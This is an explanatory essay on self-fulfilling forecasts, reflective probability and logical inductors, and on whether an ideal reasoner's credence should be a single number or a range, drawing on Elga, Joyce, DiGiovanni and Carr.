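Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the machine announces a 40% or lower chance of failure, because depositors stay calm. If the machine announces 60% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the actual chance is 90%. For announcements between 40% and 60%, the actual chance rises steadily from 10% to 90%.

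| Announced | Flood | Reservoir runs dry | Bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 74% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 62% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 38% | 90% |
| 90% | 0% | 26% | 90% |

In the bank example, 10%, 50% and 90% are all accurate probabilities of failure, because each would be correct if the depositors were told it. Two machines with the same prior and the same data could therefore choose different answers without either making an error. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10%, although the depositors would prefer it because the bank would be less likely to fail.

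The flood example has no fixed point because f jumps. A continuous f always has at least one fixed point. Since f(q) can't be below q when q is 0 or above q when q is 1, the two must be equal for some q from 0 to 1.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating an announcement as an action whose effects the machine can predict. For each possible q, the prior and the data determine one probability for the event if the machine announces q, so f is unique. The difficulty arises only in choosing which number to announce. In their design, a separate layer of software makes that choice by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer of several fixed points. If there is no fixed point, it can announce the number that comes closest to being one. For the flood, that number is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points.

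### Keeping the prediction secret

The machine could instead predict what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. This gives one number in each example: 100% for the flood if the town leaves its barrier open without a warning, 80% for the reservoir, and 10% for the bank if the depositors stay calm. Sealing such predictions and comparing them with the outcomes later would be a good way to test the machine.

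But the number may stop being accurate as soon as somebody acts on it, and people usually ask for predictions in order to act on them. Withholding a forecast can also have effects, since depositors who are used to a daily forecast might panic on the day it doesn't appear. Even if the number is kept secret, anyone with a copy of the program can calculate it and make the event depend on it, much as Putnam's construction does with a sequence of bits.

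### Statements about the reasoner's own credence

Keeping the answer secret does not help when a statement is about the credence itself. Let G be the statement "The reasoner's credence in G is below 1/2." If the credence is 0.4, G is true, and if it is 0.6, G is false. A reasoner that knew its own credences exactly would have no stable answer. Even at exactly 1/2, it would know that its credence was not below 1/2 and so be certain that G was false.

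G resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." The logician Alfred Tarski used the liar to show that no sufficiently expressive, consistent language can define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around this result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to its sentences. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

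if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The reasoner is certain that its credence lies between any two fractions on either side of the true value, however close together they are, but it need not be certain of the exact value. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how this affects sentences like G. If P(G) were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that its credence was above 1/2, so P(G) would have to be 0. If P(G) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that its credence was below 1/2, so P(G) would have to be 1. The same kind of contradiction rules out every value except 1/2. If P(G) is 1/2, the reasoner is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can give a probability of 1/2 to its credence being slightly below 1/2, and therefore to G.

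The uncertainty fills in the earlier function's jump at 1/2 with a vertical line, which contains a fixed point. Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The same method would not work for the flood forecast, because the town reads the exact number. If the machine tossed a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 50%, floods would happen about half the time, but anyone who saw the number would know whether one was coming.

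According to the *Walkthrough*, a reasoner that satisfies the principle can't be certain that it does, because that certainty leads to a contradiction. The original proof doesn't provide a way to calculate the probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* shows that a program can approach some such set of probabilities through a series of guesses, but a user could not generally tell how close a given guess was.

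Logical inductors, whose credences are market prices, reach a similar answer by a method a program can carry out. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "The price of this sentence today is below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. The prices therefore converge to 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell whether they will fall above or below it.

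Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. As the time approaches, becoming more confident gives you a reason to doubt the claim, and becoming less confident gives you a reason to believe it, so you end up very near 80%. Your friend can find out whether the claim is true by reading the scanner. Similarly, an observer with enough computing power could calculate a logical inductor's exact price for such a sentence in advance. The observer should then give the sentence a credence of 0 or 1, while the inductor's own credence stays close to 80%.

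## Whether the answer should be one number or a range

A logical inductor assigns one probability to every statement, even a statement about that probability. The fourth premise of the argument for one correct probability is that a superintelligence's posterior should also give each statement a single number. Some philosophers and statisticians reject this premise. They think that when evidence is thin or conflicting, a reasoner should have an imprecise credence, which covers a range of probabilities.

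### Sets of probability functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) models such a reasoner with a set of probability functions instead of one, as Weatherson did in answering Belot. Each function is coherent, and when the reasoner learns E, it conditions every function on E. If the set contains every prior from 1% to 10% for the unsigned manuscript, then after a match of style it runs from 15% to 67%. Moderate permissivism allowed the same numbers but only one per reasoner, while a reasoner with an imprecise credence has the whole set.

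The set of probability functions contains more information than the range of probabilities it gives each statement. A reasoner who knows nothing about a coin's bias might have a credence ranging from 0 to 1 in heads, and the same in tails. But every function in the set gives heads and tails probabilities that sum to 1, so the reasoner is certain that the coin will land on one or the other.

A range from 15% to 67% differs from a rounded number because you would take one side of an even bet on the manuscript at 15% and the other side at 67%. A reader of Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* argued that a credence of 0.50496847 in rain sounds silly only because so many digits suggest that they all matter. That may be right about rain, but it doesn't apply to a range this wide.

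Having a range of credences is different from having a sharp credence and not knowing what it is, as Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle illustrates. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone who maximizes expected winnings, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. So no hidden sharp credence explains both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 for blue can explain them if the person dislikes unknown odds. Some economists instead explain the choices by people's suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

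A range of credences also differs from uncertainty about a physical chance. The reasoner who found chances of 0.4 and 0.6 equally credible for a coin still had a single credence in heads. Its credence would range from 0.4 to 0.6 only if it had no particular credence in either chance.

### The case for ranges

The most popular example in favor of ranges comes from a paper that argues against them, Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics about such bags and no obvious symmetries, so 54% seems no better than 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

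James Joyce argues that a single exact probability claims more than sparse evidence supports. In a passage that Carr (2019) quotes in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, he considers a coin of completely unknown bias. A reasoner with equal credence in every bias gives a probability of 17/101 to fewer than 17 heads in the next 100 tosses. That is 1/606 more than the 1/6 probability that a fair die lands on one. If a bet on each result pays $100, the reasoner has to value the coin bet about 17 cents more than the die bet. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to justify that difference.

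Defenders of sharp credences reply that ignorance appears in how a credence responds to new evidence. After three heads in a row, the reasoner with equal credence in every bias raises its credence in another head from 50% to 80%, while one who knows the coin is fair stays at 50%. So a sharp credence need not hide ignorance, but this doesn't answer Joyce's point about the die, because the 17/101 still comes from the choice of prior.

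DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues for ranges because choosing a single number can be arbitrary. The principles a reasoner accepts, such as fitting the evidence and preferring simple hypotheses, may leave open several ways of weighing the considerations. Picking one of the resulting numbers then adds something that neither the principles nor the evidence supports. His example is whether a pause in AI development would lower existential risk. A pause could give safety researchers more time, but reckless developers might ignore it and become more dangerous. Someone who has thought hard about this might be unable to say which effect is more likely, without thinking they are exactly equally likely.

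A small piece of evidence shows how that state of mind differs from a credence of 50%. DiGiovanni imagines that the number of signatures on an open letter for a pause rises from about 34,000 to 40,000. Suppose this has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in favor of a pause lowering the risk. A credence of exactly 50% rises to 51.2%, so the reasoner thinks a pause is more likely to help than not. A range from 45% to 65% becomes 46% to 66%, which still includes 50%, so the reasoner still has no view on whether a pause is more likely to help than not.

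A range can arise even when the starting probabilities are sharp. Suppose a reasoner is 60% confident of one statement and 70% confident of another, and has no evidence about how they are related. Coherence then allows any credence from 30% to 60% that both are true, much as the survey with missing answers allowed any share from 40% to 60%. Treating the statements as independent gives 42%, but that requires an extra assumption.

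The harder question is how wide the range should be. A reasoner that refuses every arbitrary assumption may be unable to learn, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. In the cube factory, it would have to allow every probability between 0 and 1. If its credence in a hypothesis starts with that range, ordinary evidence never narrows it, because some probability functions in its set start so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence leaves them there.

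The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result for complete ignorance and recommended priors that assume a little more. Suppose the set contains every beta prior worth two imaginary tosses, however they are divided between heads and tails. The credence in heads at first runs from 0% to 100%. After 10 tosses, half of them heads, it runs from 42% to 58%, and after 100 it runs from 49% to 51%. The range narrows this quickly only because somebody chose to make the priors worth two tosses rather than, say, two million.

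### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational agents always have sharp credences, meaning single numbers rather than ranges, because there is no good account of how a range should guide action. Suppose a reasoner's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers it two bets in a row, and it knows in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The table gives the expected gain under three of the credence functions in the reasoner's set.

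| Choice | Rain 10% probable | Rain 45% probable | Rain 80% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | $12.50 | $3.75 | −$5.00 |
| Bet B only | −$7.50 | $1.25 | $10.00 |
| Both | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A reasoner with a sharp credence always accepts at least one bet, since A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. Under maximality, the most natural rule for a reasoner with a range, the reasoner prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected gain under every probability function in the set. Each bet is then optional when considered on its own, so the reasoner may refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a certain $5.

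Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The reasoner could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 45%, but then it would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and an exact price seems as arbitrary as an exact credence. Or its range could narrow after each choice to fit that choice. But then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, even though choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.

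It could also plan to accept B whenever it refuses A. Elga objects that, for someone who cares only about money, accepting B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. DiGiovanni likewise rejects the principle that a rational choice depends only on future consequences. If past choices can matter, a reasoner can compare whole plans, and accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every probability function in its set.

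Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who insists that refusing both bets can be rational. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that it can be. But most people would find it odd for a superintelligence to turn down a guaranteed profit it could foresee, so defenders of ranges need either plans or a different rule.

### White's coin

In Roger White's puzzle about learning, a reasoner has a very wide range of credences in a statement X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails markings so that the reasoner can't tell which side is which, then toss the coin. It lands with "X" facing up. What should the reasoner's credence in heads be?

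Let x be the credence that one function in the set gives to X. If X is true, "X" faces up when the coin lands heads, which has a probability of x/2. If X is false, "X" faces up when the coin lands tails, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2. Therefore

P(heads | "X" faces up) = (x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x

| Credence in X | Heads before looking | Heads after seeing "X" | Heads after seeing "not X" |
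|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

If the reasoner's credence in X ranges from 10% to 80%, seeing "X" widens its credence in heads from exactly 50% to that same range, and seeing "not X" widens it to a range from 20% to 90%. This widening is called dilation. If its credence in X ranges from 0% to 100%, its credence in heads will too, whichever side faces up. White objects that a reasoner who knows what its credence will be after looking should already have that credence.

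Defenders of ranges reply that what the reasoner sees is relevant to heads unless its credence in X is exactly 50%. The two reasoners who disagreed about G also moved apart after seeing a coin land heads, and each updated correctly. In White's puzzle, the expected value of each function's credence in heads also stays at 50%, since the credence is equally likely to become x or 1 − x, which average 1/2. This reply shows that dilation involves no mistake in conditioning, but looking at the coin can still leave the reasoner worse at making decisions.

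### Acting on a range

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that a cautious rule avoids the trouble with the two bets. Under this rule, the reasoner chooses the option whose lowest expected gain, across all the functions in its set, is highest. The reasoner foresees that if it accepts A, it will also accept B to guarantee the $5, and that if it refuses A, it will refuse B too. It therefore accepts both.

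But this rule sometimes requires a reasoner to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose it can bet on White's coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. Before looking, it expects to gain exactly $2.50. After looking, its lowest expected result is a loss of $7.50 or $5, depending on which side it saw, so it would decline the bet. A reasoner that foresaw this would pay up to $2.50 not to look. Good's proof that a reasoner expects free evidence to do no harm fails for this rule.

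Maximality has a different problem, which is that it permits too much. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, comparing a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants the wishes of sick children. Bed nets may increase population growth, which would have many effects on technology, animals and the distant future. If one charity comes out better under some functions in the set and the other comes out better under others, maximality permits giving to either. DiGiovanni replies that the rule still provides clear guidance for everyday goals, such as not walking blindly into traffic. He attributes the permissiveness to the goal of improving the whole future impartially, and suggests using other moral reasons to choose among the permitted options.

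A 2026 essay objected that maximality ignores most of the information in a range. For an even bet on whether a pause would lower the risk, only the ends of the range matter, so 45% to 65% gives the same verdict as 1% to 99%. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but not a reason to think the reasoner's credence should have been sharp. When someone asks a machine how probable a statement is, the machine can report the whole range and let them choose a decision rule.

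### Accuracy

The accuracy argument for coherence is harder to extend to ranges. It used a penalty under which a reasoner with a sharp credence expects that credence to be penalized less than any other sharp credence. To extend it, we would want a penalty that also applies to ranges and keeps this property, so that no reasoner has a reason to abandon its credence without new evidence.

A credence in X that runs from 20% to 80% treats X and not-X alike, so its penalty for inaccuracy should be the same number, k, whether X is true or false. If the penalty for a sharp credence is its squared distance from the truth (1 if X is true, 0 if false), a credence of exactly 50% has a penalty of 0.25 in both cases. If k is above 0.25, the range is certain to be less accurate than the sharp credence. If k is below 0.25, the range is certain to be more accurate, even when X is that a fair coin will land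 heads. If k is exactly 0.25, accuracy gives no reason to choose the range over the single number.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a general result of this kind in 2012. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend it slightly and conclude that Joyce cannot hold both that accuracy makes credences rational and that credences can be imprecise.

A defender of ranges can give up the first view. DiGiovanni does something like this when he says that performance alone cannot show which beliefs are rational. The result therefore doesn't refute ranges, but it means their defenders can't use the argument that many Bayesians consider the best one for having coherent credences at all.

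### Carr's alternative

The ends of a range need a justification too. Carr asks how the evidence about the stranger's bag could require a credence from 20% to 80% but rule out one from 20% to 80.001%. A defender of ranges might say that the ends are vague and that some probability functions in the set count for more than others. Carr answers that such a weighting is the reasoner's credence about which credences the evidence supports. The reasoner can therefore have a sharp credence that the next object is toothpaste and still be uncertain whether that credence is rational.

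Carr also considers the possibility that the evidence doesn't settle on one number. Even then, the credence doesn't have to be unclear too. Rationality may require a sharp credence, though it is indeterminate which one. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers tomorrow, and you turn up in a borderline shade. It is indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but I am not obliged to pay you in some indeterminate way.

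The table shows what a machine would report about the manuscript under each view after a style match, if the acceptable priors run from 1% to 10%. The 5% prior in the first row is only an example.

| View | What the machine should report |
|---|---|
| Exactly one sharp credence is rational | The correct number, such as 49% |
| Several sharp credences are rational | Its own number, from 15% to 67% |
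| One range is rational | 15% to 67% |
| It is indeterminate which sharp credence is required | A number from 15% to 67%, with doubt about whether it is the right one |

DiGiovanni accepts that the exact ends of a range are partly arbitrary, because putting a vague belief into numbers requires some choice about where the range ends. But he says that picking one number involves a second arbitrary choice as well, about how to weigh the evidence. He adds that how to weight the functions is often as unsettled as the original question, because intuitions about the weights conflict too.

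Carr's view weakens the argument that unclear evidence calls for a range, since a reasoner can express its doubts without one. But the view doesn't identify the correct number, and Carr says it shouldn't. Two machines that followed it could report 20% and 60% for the same statement, with no fact about which was right.

### Whether unlimited computing power would remove the range

Some ranges come from unfinished calculations. A simulation with a million random samples typically estimates a probability of 50% to within about 0.1 percentage points, and a hundred million samples reduce that to about 0.01. Similarly, a limited reasoner's credence in a claim about a distant digit of π becomes 0 or 1 once it calculates the digit. If every range were like this, each would only approximate the answer from one ideal prior, and a superintelligence could make the range as narrow as it liked.

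Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism uses ranges of probabilities for a reasoner smaller than its world. Such a reasoner can't store a full description of the world, so the truth may be missing from its list of hypotheses. The theory therefore lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, "every second bit is 0" becomes the set of all probability functions that agree with this rule, whatever they imply about the other bits. The reasoner chooses the plan with the best expected result in the worst case that its hypothesis allows, so it can benefit from the rule even if a more powerful adversary chooses the other bits. When it updates, it also keeps track of what was at stake in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that it doesn't regret its original plan. The theory guarantees the reasoner a level of success without giving it a single probability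 for each of the other bits.

Joyce and DiGiovanni make a stronger claim. As Elga describes the view, a reasoner with the same evidence about the stranger's bag and unlimited computing power would still be wrong to have a very precise credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides use sharp credences as an ideal. One side thinks only limited computation and self-knowledge keep us from that ideal, while the other thinks a reasoner also needs better evidence to reach it.

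Jesse Clifton, who wrote most of an appendix to DiGiovanni's essay, applies the stronger claim to ideal reasoners. Clifton suggests that a superintelligent version of ourselves could find some theories of physics clearly simpler than others, but have no answer for the remaining comparisons. Solomonoff's prior wouldn't settle these cases, because it depends on a choice of programming language. Several languages may seem equally natural, and a faster computer wouldn't help us choose between them.

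One critic called it a very strong claim that no single prior represents what someone knows. For a coin of unknown bias, a prior over the possible biases seems to represent that knowledge, but Joyce's comparison with the die shows that the choice of this prior also has consequences the evidence doesn't support. DiGiovanni responded by asking for a prior probability that a superintelligence from Earth will have values close to ours in 1,000 years, and for a reason why only that prior fits what the critic knows. Each thought the other had to prove more.

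Another 2026 essay defends acting on a best guess. Its author argues that people can have good reasons they can't yet state, as mathematicians do when they believe a conjecture before anyone proves it, and that someone may eventually find a formal theory of such reasons. The author also sees no sharp line between geopolitical forecasts, where precise numbers do better than chance, and forecasts about the distant future. DiGiovanni had already objected to the argument from forecasting because success in one area may not carry over to another, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance around five years ahead.

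The same essay holds that unknown considerations cancel out on average. Suppose Alice has two hidden piles of objects, and you have weak reasons to think the left one is heavier and weak reasons to think the right one is. She then takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to you. The author takes this as slight evidence that the left pile is still heavier, since she was more likely to pick an object from the heavier pile. A reader replied that the pebble is new evidence strong enough to outweigh the old reasons, and proposed a fairer test in which wind blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Judging which pile is heavier by the dust alone assumes that the earlier reasons balanced exactly.

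The reader's test shows that the two sides disagree about whether an ideal prior exists. If one does, it determines whether the reasons balance, and enough computing power could in principle reveal the answer. Otherwise, there is no answer to find. How much this matters depends on the evidence. Suppose the natural universal machine and the gruesome one were the only two acceptable choices. After ten green emeralds, an ideal reasoner's credence that the next one is green would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. After twenty, it would cover less than one percentage point.
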